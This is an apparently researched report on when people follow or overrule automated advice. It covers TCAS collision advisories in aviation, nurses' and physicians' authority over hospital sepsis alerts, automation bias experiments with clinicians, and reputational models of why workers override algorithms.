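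Even with the adjusted method, nearly half of the responses were wrong in some way. Crews did worst when they had to climb or descend rather than level off. After eight seconds, they were correctly following only 44 of 148 climb advisories and 41 of 122 descend advisories. Airline crews responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for business jet crews.

Slowness alone does not seem to explain why some crews failed to respond. Eight seconds into a climb advisory, 35 crews had shown no measurable response. Four seconds later, 13 of those advisories had ended, but 20 of the remaining 22 crews still had not responded and the other two were moving the wrong way. Radar data cannot show whether those pilots refused the command, misunderstood it or failed to notice it, and the study did not investigate their reasons.

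Ignoring an advisory appears to reduce the distance between aircraft in close encounters. Under the strict method, aircraft whose crews followed a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet when crews flew the opposite way. But these averages come from only four and two encounters, respectively.

### Refusal, misunderstanding and delay

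EUROCONTROL, with help from IATA, surveyed 3,800 pilots to learn why pilots do not comply. About 15 percent of those who had experienced an advisory in the previous five years said at least one had been impossible to follow or that the crew had not followed it precisely. EUROCONTROL estimates from their answers that crews did not follow about 11 percent of advisories. That is far lower than the radar figures, perhaps because a pilot who responds a little late or too gently will usually remember having complied. Pilots may also be reluctant to report breaking a rule, even anonymously.

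In more than 70 percent of cases where crews had no valid reason for not following the advisory, they based their decision on seeing the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL's summary sheet *TCAS RA Not Followed* gives a lower figure of 45 percent, apparently because it includes cases with a valid reason. It also says that pilots did not follow 15 percent of advisories, but that figure is the share of pilots who had experienced an advisory not being followed.

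The survey provides only weak evidence about rank. First officers supplied 47 percent of the reports about advisories that crews did not follow and 41 percent of the reports about advisories that crews followed. EUROCONTROL suggests that junior pilots may be more willing to report what someone else in the cockpit did, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Pilots can make dangerous mistakes when they trust their own eyes over an automated advisory. EUROCONTROL describes an incident in which the pilot of a regional jet got an advisory to climb, saw an ultralight aircraft and judged that it was above him. He descended to pass beneath it, but it was 200 feet below. The two aircraft came within about 130 metres of each other horizontally.

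In another case, the captain of a Boeing 777 received a TCAS command to descend through the altitude of a smaller jet that was climbing towards him. He thought this would bring the aircraft closer together, so he ignored the command and a stronger one that followed. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. TCAS gives no explanation for its commands, and there would hardly be time for one, but a pilot who thinks a command is wrong still has to follow it.

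A different 777 crew repeated the mistake made at Überlingen. They had missed an altitude limit after takeoff, and the controller urgently told them to descend. They kept descending after a resolution advisory to climb and came within 200 feet vertically of another aircraft. Two of the three pilots had never received a resolution advisory in flight.

Refusing a command is sometimes easier to defend. The crew of a Bombardier regional jet had abandoned a landing and were flying low when they got an advisory to descend because of an Airbus climbing nearby. They could see the Airbus and thought the ground was the greater danger, so they turned away instead of descending. The rule allows pilots to put the safety of their own aircraft first, so they keep some discretion even when a command has the highest formal authority.

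Regulators had settled who had authority years before these studies, but many pilots still went by what they saw or what the controller said. A rule can establish who should have given way, but the outcome depends on what the pilot notices, understands and believes in the few seconds available.

Clearer wording can help when the problem is misunderstanding. An older version of TCAS often gave the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was supposed to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but many climbed or descended faster. Engineers replaced it with "Level off, level off". They also improved how the system handles a crew that does not comply. If one aircraft follows its advisory and the other moves in the same direction, as happened at Überlingen, the newer version can reverse the commands so that the aircraft that complied moves out of the way.

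Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow the advisory, either through the autopilot or with guidance on their displays. This should mainly help pilots who are willing to comply but respond slowly or imprecisely. A captain who is sure the other aircraft is above him can still disconnect the autopilot.

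## Who may overrule an alert in a hospital

In a hospital, a doctor may be able to treat a sepsis alert as a suggestion while a nurse caring for the same patient has to follow it. In an aircraft, by contrast, a collision avoidance command binds the captain and the first officer equally.

### One alert on two screens

Northern Light Health, a hospital group in Maine, uses a fairly simple sepsis alert based on fixed rules. According to the group's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), the alert fires when a patient's chart contains at least two signs of widespread inflammation, such as a fever or a fast pulse, and at least one sign of a failing organ.

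When a sepsis alert fires, the patient's nurse sees an icon on her patient list and a pop-up message. She must notify the provider, meaning a physician or another clinician who can write orders, and document that she did. Clicking a red X clears the message and stops it from reappearing, but she still has to notify the provider. The chart records the time of the alert, the readings that triggered it and the time she passed it on. No new sepsis alert will fire for that patient for 48 hours, unless the patient goes into septic shock.

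A provider who opens the chart also sees an alert, but can reject it. Northern Light Health's *Use the Sepsis Module* (2025) tells providers to pick a reason from a menu if sepsis isn't indicated. They can also read the chart first and enter "Sepsis Not Indicated" as an order. If they suspect sepsis, they open a module that proposes antibiotics, fluids and tests, and sign the orders they want. In January 2026 the group replaced the module with a standard treatment plan, but told staff that alerts would fire in the same places as before (Northern Light Health, 2026).

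The nurses' guide has no equivalent of "Sepsis Not Indicated". A nurse who thinks a patient's pulse is fast because he is in pain can say so when she calls the provider, and presumably write it in her notes, but she still has to call.

*Inpatient Sepsis WorkFlow Process* (2017), an older handout from MU Health Care, a Missouri hospital system, distinguishes even more sharply between providers and nurses. Providers see the question "Do you think this patient may have sepsis?" They can answer that no treatment is needed and give a reason, which silences the alert for seven days unless the patient's condition changes. Nurses get a form on which they check the vital signs, note any history that suggests an infection and name the provider they have paged. If nobody has ordered a lactate test, a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is, the software orders one when the nurse signs the form.

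### How a protocol turns advice into an instruction

Staff have to act on a sepsis score only if something besides the score requires it, often a standing order. In a standing order, a hospital's senior clinicians approve tests or treatments in advance for every patient who meets certain criteria, so nurses can act without waiting for a doctor.

University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2023) attaches a standing order to a predictive model in the electronic record. When a patient meets the criteria and has not had a lactate test in the past six hours, an alert prompts the nurse to order one. The nurse then messages the physician that the test has been sent. A physician who doesn't want the test must enter an order to cancel it. The hospital's chief executive and chief of staff approved the policy, so a nurse who ignores the prompt may be departing from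 their instructions as well as the software's advice.

Under the 2023 policy, a nurse with high confidence that the patient did not have sepsis could document "not treating for sepsis", give a reason and suspend the alerts for a while. A draft revision, University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2026), omits that option, leaving an empty item where the nurse's choices used to be. It keeps the physician's power to cancel the test. The draft has no signatures or effective date, and the software may still offer nurses the old option. But the hospital classed the revision as minor or technical, which suggests that nobody drafting it saw the nurse's option as an important safeguard.

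At Munson Healthcare in Michigan, a sepsis alert automatically orders three blood tests if the patient has not had them, according to *Sepsis for ED and Hospital Nurses* (2024). For a milder alert, with inflammation but no failing organ, the nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call the provider. For sepsis or septic shock, the nurse must notify the provider immediately. The guide also states that recording a suspected infection does not generate a diagnosis, because diagnosis is outside nurses' scope of practice. That limit may be one reason so few of these workflows let a nurse rule out sepsis, since doing so resembles diagnosis.

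Hospitals have good reasons to make it easier for a nurse to start the process than to stop it. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* cites an estimate that mortality rises by about 8 percent with each hour's delay in treatment. An unnecessary blood test usually does much less harm than a missed case. Standing orders also let nurses send tests when they might otherwise have to wait for a doctor.

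The argument is weaker for treatments that can hurt the patient, and hospitals differ on which of these a nurse may start without a physician. At Lowell General Hospital in Massachusetts, a nurse can start half a litre of saline under the sepsis protocol before a physician has seen the patient. The Betsy Lehman Center, a state patient safety agency, describes this protocol as having "no decision points for the nurse to negotiate" once a patient meets the criteria. At Boston Medical Center, about 25 miles away, the nurse can send blood tests and place an intravenous line but has to ask a physician to order the fluids. A nurse in Adam Hart's position would have needed a physician's order for the drip in Boston but not in Lowell.

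Some hospitals do let nurses close an alert. In the emergency departments of Henry Ford Health (2023), also in Michigan, a triage nurse who doesn't suspect sepsis can select "No suspicion of sepsis". The alert then fires again for the bedside nurse, who can close it for everybody by giving the same answer, without a physician's agreement. A technician or paramedic who gets the alert can only record having told a nurse. The second nurse can catch the first one's mistake, but may simply repeat the first answer if she can see it. This process covers only the initial screening alert. A later alert for severe sepsis falls under each hospital's own emergency procedure.

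### Permissions by role

Charge nurses can direct bedside nurses, but they normally have the same scope of practice and so cannot prescribe. In University of Utah Health's *Process Map* (2015), the charge nurse calls the provider and tells the bedside nurse to order lactate tests. The bedside nurse therefore receives the alert as an instruction from a superior, much as Hart did.

Pharmacists have narrower discretion, over the drugs and not the alert. Under a medical staff policy printed on a Houston Methodist sepsis order form (2022), a pharmacist automatically switches one intravenous antibiotic to an equivalent oral dose when the patient meets approved criteria.

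The table combines rules from several hospitals, so no single hospital necessarily has all of them.

| Role | What they can dismiss or change alone | What needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Clear the pop-up at Northern Light Health; rule out suspected sepsis at Henry Ford Health if a second nurse agrees | Cancelling a lactate test at University of Toledo Medical Center; starting fluids or antibiotics at Boston Medical Center |
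| Charge nurse | Usually the same as a bedside nurse, with added authority to direct other nurses | Usually the same as a bedside nurse |
| Resident | Record "Sepsis Not Indicated" at Northern Light Health | Nothing in the software, though a supervising physician may want to be consulted |
| Attending physician | The same as a resident | Nothing |
| Pharmacist | Switch an antibiotic from a drip to an oral dose at Houston Methodist | Normally, any drug change that no such policy covers |

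The workflows classify both residents, who are doctors in training, and the attending physicians who supervise them as "providers". A resident a few months out of medical school can therefore dismiss an alert that a nurse with twenty years on the ward has to pass on to a provider. The resident has the required kind of licence, but may know less than the nurse about the patient, and perhaps less about sepsis.

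Doctors do use this freedom. Many of the trainees in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. In interviews for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians said they often bypassed the alert when it conflicted with their own assessment or when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis. They also dismissed it when they were busy with something urgent.

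A provider who dismisses an alert does not always dismiss it for everyone else. *Sepsis*, from the Canadian hospital group Niagara Health, notes that a provider can state why treatment was not started, but that the alert will still appear for other providers. Records of dismissals can also be misleading. At Munson Healthcare, the chart shows a sepsis alert as dismissed when the provider opens the patient's chart from it, even though the provider may only have wanted to look before deciding.

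### Melissa Beebe's blood draw

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Melissa Beebe, a cancer-ward nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to the summary of her account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. She also questioned the wearable monitors on her ward.

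Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system flagged a patient. She would have needed a physician's approval to override it, and she could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, although she knew this could expose the patient to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative for sepsis. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she told the newspaper about such alerts.

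UC Davis, by contrast, said that protocols such as drawing blood after an alert are recommended but not required, and that nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician.

In both versions, the nurse ends up calling a physician. Beebe saw that call as asking for permission. The hospital may have meant it as a consultation between professionals, but a nurse who has to call before she can safely leave something undone will probably not notice much difference. Beebe had worked at UC Davis for more than a decade and was a union representative, so she presumably knew the rules better than most of her colleagues and was less afraid of management. If she believed she couldn't refuse,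 many newer nurses probably believed it too.

Complying was also much easier. Drawing blood takes a few minutes, whereas overriding the alert would have meant finding a physician, making the case and accepting some of the blame if the patient deteriorated. A nurse who was fairly confident that an alert was wrong could still sensibly follow it.

The negative result supports Beebe's reading of her patient, but it does not show that the test was a mistake. Leukemia can distort the white blood cell counts that many sepsis alerts rely on, but it can also leave patients very vulnerable to infection. Lowell General's protocol has a lower threshold for patients with too few infection-fighting white cells, who qualify without any other reason to suspect infection. A physician might well have told Beebe to go ahead with the test.

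At some hospitals, a nurse can draw blood for sepsis tests without a physician's agreement. Under an undated nursing protocol from UCLA Health, another University of California system, a nurse whose assessment points to sepsis draws blood for a lactate test and two sets of cultures. She also immediately notifies the physician and asks for further orders, including antibiotics.

### Can most nurses override?

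Beebe's union belongs to National Nurses United, whose surveys are the main source of figures on how many American nurses can override AI. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason, two researchers at the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, cite National Nurses United's survey of 2,300 nurses and then write that "most can't override the algorithm".

The union's own results do not support this. National Nurses United asked about two kinds of tool between January and March 2024, and for each kind a minority of nurses said they could not change its output. In hospitals with devices that capture images and sound to assess things like pain and wounds, 29 percent of nurses said they could not change the software's assessments. In hospitals with scores that predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40 percent said they could not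 modify the scores. The summary in the union's magazine gave 29 percent as the share who could not override the software, but omitted that the figure applied only to hospitals with the first kind of tool.

The ability to edit a score is also separate from the authority to override it. A nurse may be free to check on a patient more often than his risk score indicates, even if she cannot change the score. Another nurse may be able to correct the score but have no say over the resulting treatment.

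An earlier survey by the union comes closer to the claim. Of 1,042 nurses, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Within that group, 17 percent were permitted to override the algorithm, 31 percent were not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. So about two-thirds could not override it alone. But that is only about 160 people, and they answered because they had already come into conflict with an AI system, so the result is weak evidence about nurses in general. It suggests that surveys should treat "with permission" as a separate answer, because a nurse in Beebe's position could truthfully answer either yes or no when asked whether she can override the algorithm.

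The union has an interest in these findings. When it published the 2024 results, it called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care, and it campaigns for a bill of rights that includes a right to override AI decisions. Members with bad experiences may also have been more willing to answer its surveys. Hospitals have the opposite interest, because a hospital that admitted its nurses had to obey an algorithm would risk trouble with regulators and courts.

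### What nurses say they would do

Academic researchers don't have the union's stake in the answer, but their surveys mostly measure attitudes and intentions. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), Clej, Fizedean and colleagues surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing AI tools that scored patients' risk of deterioration, reordered task lists and suggested text for records. Only 47 of the nurses had any formal training on them.

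Clej and colleagues classed 26.8 percent of the nurses as tending to over-trust AI, 41.0 percent as having balanced trust and 32.2 percent as resistant. The resistant nurses had the strongest intention to override alerts and reported the least psychological safety.

The group names describe trust in AI, but the statistical model sorted nurses by six other measures: alert fatigue (growing numb to alerts after seeing too many), moral distress (distress from knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it), mental workload, psychological safety, resilience and sleep problems. The survey therefore found that 26.8 percent of nurses shared a pattern of working conditions and wellbeing that the researchers labelled as too much trust, but not that these nurses actually trusted AI too much. It is not very surprising that the groups differ on psychological safety, since it helped to define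 them. Nobody checked whether the alerts were right, so it is also hard to say whose trust was balanced.

The link with intention to override is more informative, because that measure wasn't used to form the groups. Overriding an alert can be a private act, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the aviation research, in which people who felt safer were more willing to speak up. In one questionnaire item, a risk score flags a stable patient, and nurses rate how likely they would be to dismiss the alert and carry on with their own plan, which they could do without challenging anyone. Clej and colleagues suggest that where people don't feel safe, overriding may become reflexive or covert. A nurse who is afraid to argue with a doctor, for example, might quietly dismiss an alert.

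That remains a hypothesis, since the survey measured everything at one time. Alert fatigue had the strongest association with intention to override, so some of the resistant nurses may simply have been tired of interruptions. Clej and colleagues had no logs of what the nurses actually did with alerts.

Critical care nurses in Istanbul sounded more confident. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 38 of them between April and June 2026. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. They said they would accept AI advice only if they could question, check, delay or override it. "We do not directly follow even what doctors say," said one, who therefore saw no reason to follow an AI directly. Another said that if nurses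 applied an AI's recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, the fault would be theirs. The prospect of blame, which Beebe had seen as a reason to comply, gave this nurse a reason to check the AI.

Thirty-five of the 38 nurses said they rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care. They were describing how they would treat a system most of them had barely used, and they were speaking in front of colleagues, with nurses leading the discussion. Few professionals in that setting would admit that they would follow a computer's recommendations.

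Nurse managers at another Turkish hospital were less confident about nurses' independence. *Professional Autonomy in Nursing Practice* (Özaras Öz and Yildiz, 2026) reports interviews with 15 of them, who said that physician-centered structures, hierarchical norms and heavy workloads limited nurses' ability to decide for themselves. The interviews were not about AI, but a nurse who would reject a computer's advice in a focus group may find it harder to do so when a doctor has adopted that advice.

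### What nurses do when the software lets them disagree

Records from a pediatric intensive care unit show that nurses stopped about 95 percent of the alerts they screened from going any further. In *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, an automated alert prompted the bedside nurse to fill in a second screening score, and a score of four or more triggered a huddle, a short team meeting at the bedside. In the first group of patients, 895 alerts led to 503 completed nurse screens, of which 40 reached the threshold. In the second group, 12 of 532 screens did.

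These nurses may have been no bolder than Beebe, since their hospital had made disagreement part of the job and they could give a low score without phoning a physician. The counts do not show whether the low scores were correct, and a scoring form somewhat constrains a nurse's judgment. Still, the counts record behavior, which neither the Romanian nor the Istanbul study could do.

Other systems do not record nurses' disagreement. *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System* reports how nurses on an obstetric unit responded to 2,643 alerts. They chose "MD aware, ongoing treatment" for 52 percent of the alerts and "Will notify MD" for 28 percent. For another 16 percent they recorded that they had provided treatment and were monitoring the patient, and for 3 percent that they were not directly caring for her. They left fewer than 1 percent unacknowledged.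 The menu had no option for disagreeing with an alert, so a nurse who thought one was wrong had to choose another response or leave it unacknowledged. A manager reading the log would see almost perfect compliance but could not tell how often the nurses disagreed.

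## How seniority and expertise affect reliance on AI advice

Doctors can usually dismiss an alert that a nurse has to pass on to someone else, and many do. Permissions explain part of this, but senior people might still overrule AI more often if everyone had the same permissions. They may know more and so be better at spotting bad advice. They may also face less scrutiny, because an attending physician who rejects an alert answers to fewer people than a new nurse does. Deferring to software might also damage their reputation, which depends on their having good judgment.

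If senior people overrule AI because they know more, they should reject wrong advice more often than juniors without rejecting more of the correct advice, whether or not anyone is watching. People protecting their standing should also reject some correct advice, especially when others can see how often they follow the AI. If the risk of being penalized matters, the same person should behave differently when the penalty for a mistaken override changes. A good test would give right and wrong advice to people of different ranks, and randomly vary who sees their choices and who is penalized for their mistakes. Most experiments on AI advice only compare people with different amounts of experience, who face no real penalties, so they provide much less evidence about standing or penalties than about knowledge.

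### Novices and experts given wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often review X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI.

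About 28 percent of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 42 percent of the other physicians. The radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses. Experts may therefore think less of AI advice and still follow it.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggested ratings they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced,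 accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

Newer experiments are smaller but also find that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI that sometimes flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated scans with such features clean 63 percent of the time on their own but 23 percent of the time with the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63 percent of the time either way.

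Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, led a 2026 experiment in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. His team moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, adding heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on roughly halved how often readers followed a wrong rating. With the heatmaps, the most experienced readers still went wrong in about one in six of the altered cases.

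| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced or specialised | Most experienced or specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong | 80.2% | 54.5% |
| Pesapane's team | Followed a wrong rating shown before their own reading, without heatmaps | 41.7% | 30.0% |
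| Aneurysm study | Fall in clean ratings after a false AI finding | 40 points | None |

Pesapane's experiment had only two readers at each level of experience, so one unusually careful radiologist could have produced much of the gap. All four experiments also used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate in a working product, so the percentages do not show how often AI misleads doctors in practice. But in all four, the more experienced doctors were misled less often, which fits the idea that senior people overrule bad advice partly because they can recognise it.

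### How experts go wrong

Experience seems to give less protection when the AI fails to flag something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same ones with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent. But they correctly cleared more of the 14 cases where the AI raised a false alarm, 39 percent instead of 21 percent.

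These readers could apparently discount a false alarm but were reassured when the AI found nothing. Eye tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47) in the cancers the AI had missed, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Because the difference was small, less searching may be only part of the explanation. But these were omission errors, and a reader who hasn't seen the tumour has no reason to overrule the AI.

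Experts can also be persuaded to give up a correct answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave dermatology questions to 46 physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, and could change their own answer. This raised their overall accuracy from 71 to 83 percent.

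Some physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer after seeing incorrect AI advice. They did so in only 2 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in 15 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The convincing citations were not randomly assigned, so physicians who were already unsure may have been readier both to see support and to switch. Still, the physicians seem to have been responding to what looked like evidence, which is usually desirable in an expert but here made a wrong answer more persuasive.

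### Are senior people just stubborn?

If senior people reject AI advice to protect their standing, they should also tend to stick to their own wrong answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* summarizes research by Jussupow and colleagues that gives this some support. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

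The same 2026 paper notes that physicians often get no feedback on their diagnoses, so an expert may never learn that the AI was right.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* provides evidence to the contrary. It compared medical students and primary care physicians diagnosing middle-ear infections with what they believed was an AI. Its index of automation bias, on which values above 1 mean that the AI was misleading people, fell from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years' experience. A second index, of how much people stuck to their own wrong diagnoses, also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. The most experienced physicians were therefore better at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, as one would expect if knowledge explained the difference.

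Dermatology professionals in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) were much more stubborn than the physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85 percent of the time on average, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10 percent of the time. Chanda and colleagues' physicians did each about 65 percent of the time. Two groups from the same specialty can evidently look stubborn or open-minded depending on the task and what the AI shows them.

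Seniority and expertise usually rise together, but *Friend or Foe?*, a field study by Weiguang Wang, Guodong Gao and Ritu Agarwal, measured them separately. The researchers introduced an AI tool for coding medical charts at a large company. Workers who had coded more charts gained more from the tool, while workers with more seniority gained less because they trusted it less. The researchers think senior workers' broader responsibilities explain this. In INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), Agarwal says senior employees shy away from AI because they see the risks of relying on it.

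This finding fits poorly with the idea that senior people overrule AI because they have less to fear. These senior workers may have been warier of AI because they had more responsibility. However, the study measured productivity, not how often workers overruled AI, and the link to responsibility is the researchers' interpretation.

### Overriding to look skilled

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, uses a mathematical model to show why a worker might override an algorithm that he knows is better than he is. The worker predicts which of two things will happen, using his own hunch and the algorithm's prediction. A strong worker's hunches are more accurate than the algorithm, and a weak worker's are less accurate. Only the worker knows which kind he is. The manager sees both predictions and later the outcome, and the worker wants the manager to think he is strong.

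Decisions would be most accurate if strong workers followed their hunches and weak workers followed the algorithm. But then only strong workers would override the algorithm, so any override would convince the manager that the worker was strong, even if the decision turned out to be wrong. Weak workers would notice this and start overriding too.

In the model, workers whose overrides are usually wrong would not override the AI every time they disagreed with it, because the manager would start to hold that against them. They override just often enough that overriding and following the AI are equally good for their reputation.

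Suppose half of workers are strong and right 90 percent of the time, half are weak and right 60 percent of the time, and the algorithm is right 80 percent of the time. In 100 predictions, a weak worker disagrees with the algorithm about 44 times. The algorithm is right in 32 of those cases and the worker in 12. With these numbers, Weitzner's equation implies that the weak worker overrides the algorithm in about 55 percent of disagreements, or 24 times in 100 predictions. A strong worker overrides it 26 times, so the manager can't tell them apart by counting overrides.

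The manager can still learn about a worker's skill from the results. Per 100 predictions, a strong worker makes 18 correct overrides and a weak one makes about 6.6. After a correct override, the chance that the worker is strong is therefore 18 out of 24.6, or 73 percent. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| What the manager sees | Chance that the worker is strong |
|---|---|
| Worker overrode the algorithm and was right | 73% |
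| Worker agreed with the algorithm and was right | 54% |
| Worker overrode the algorithm and was wrong | 31% |
| Worker agreed with the algorithm and was wrong | 13% |

When a weak worker disagrees with the algorithm, the manager puts the worker's chance of being strong at about 43 percent on average, whether he follows the algorithm or overrules it. The worker's accuracy falls to 69 percent, compared with 80 percent if he always followed the algorithm, so his employer is worse off. Across weak and strong workers, accuracy is 79.5 percent, slightly below the algorithm alone and well below the 85 percent that workers and the algorithm could have achieved together.

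The incentive to override would disappear if the manager could not see the algorithm's prediction, but Weitzner doubts that firms could keep it hidden, since other employees usually build and maintain the software. The incentive is also weaker when workers make many decisions, because the manager soon learns how good they are. The model therefore does not clearly predict that senior people will override more, since a surgeon with a thirty-year record has less to prove than a new analyst whose manager is still judging their ability.

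### What relying on AI does to a reputation

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether being watched changes how people use AI advice. He hired 450 American freelancers to identify blurred images, with suggestions from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. All of them knew that a human resources specialist would help decide who got more work at double the pay. For a randomly chosen two-thirds, the specialist would see both their accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

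Those workers switched on 26.2 percent of images, compared with 30.5 percent for workers whose reliance was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. They had not become choosier about which advice to reject, and their accuracy fell about as much as it would have if they had overridden advice at random. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record made no difference.

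This experiment is the best evidence that concern for one's standing can cause overrides, because Almog varied visibility and little else. The effect was similar for freelancers with more and less experience on the platform, and none of them held a rank, so the experiment doesn't show that senior people are more concerned about their standing. In his companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people also followed the AI less when others could see, even though no money or future work depended on the impression they made.

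The workers' fears were partly justified. When Almog paid some of them to pick accurate colleagues, they marked people down for relying on AI, and three extra switches to the AI's answer counted against a colleague slightly more than one wrong answer did. He also cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and judged those who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills.

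Patients may think the same way. Weitzner cites a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. The penalty probably depends on how the professional uses the tool. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), people watched a technician scan a patient for a blood clot. They judged the technician's expertise differently depending on whether the technician consulted reference material, asked an AI for help or had an AI monitor the scan and offer corrections.

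### When an override looks like disobedience

In Weitzner's model, overriding the AI carries no penalty, and a manager may take it as a sign of talent. But a nurse or a benefits clerk often works under a manager who expects compliance. None of these studies tests how this reputational incentive works for these workers, so what follows is an inference.

Almog's own model allows reputational concerns to push reliance on AI in either direction. Someone who cares only about accuracy should follow the AI whenever they are less sure of their own answer than the AI is reliable. They will reject some advice they should have taken if relying on the AI hurts their reputation, and follow some they should have rejected if overriding it does. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a clerk who disagrees with it and is 90 percent sure of her own answer should overrule it. But if she considers the penalty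 for overriding as bad as losing 15 points of accuracy, she will follow the AI, because she would need to be more than 95 percent sure to overrule it.

A nurse may also get little credit for being right. The manager in Weitzner's model always learns the outcome. But if Melissa Beebe had refused to draw her patient's blood and he had stayed well, there would have been no test result to show she was right, whereas if he had deteriorated, everyone would have known that she ignored the alert. A manager who is certain that no nurse can outperform the software also will not take an override as a sign of skill.

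Rank alone does not determine whether someone has an incentive to follow or overrule an AI recommendation. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed was senior, but still felt a need to defend any departure from the system's suggestions. One person can also face both pressures at once. A resident who follows every alert may look weak to the attending physician but like a model of compliance to the hospital's quality department.

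## How an algorithm changes what junior staff can say to senior staff

A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may have to justify herself to a superior. If she agrees with it, she can use it to get the superior's attention. A doctor can easily doubt a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell, but a score that the hospital has told everyone to act on is harder to dismiss.

### A score as grounds for calling a doctor

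Hospitals used such scores long before they had machine learning. An early warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs to help staff notice when a patient is getting worse. In Britain's National Early Warning Score, a patient who takes 21 breaths a minute gets two points. A pulse of 100, a temperature of 38.5°C and an oxygen saturation of 95 percent add one point each. Together these make five, the score at which the nurse should ask for an urgent review.

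Without the score, a nurse who phones a doctor because she is worried about a patient has to rely on the doctor's opinion of her. The score lets her report that the patient has reached a threshold set by senior clinicians. A doctor who still doesn't come is going against hospital policy, and the high score will be in the chart. The nurse also has some protection if the patient turns out to be fine, because she was following the rules when she called. So the score can make her feel more entitled to speak up and make the doctor more likely to listen.

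Sepsis protocols that nurses can start themselves work similarly. KevinMD's *Nurse initiated protocols for sepsis* (2025), an opinion piece, points out that early sepsis can look like flu, pancreatitis or heart failure. It argues that protocols reduce a nurse's uncertainty by tying early treatment to "objective criteria".

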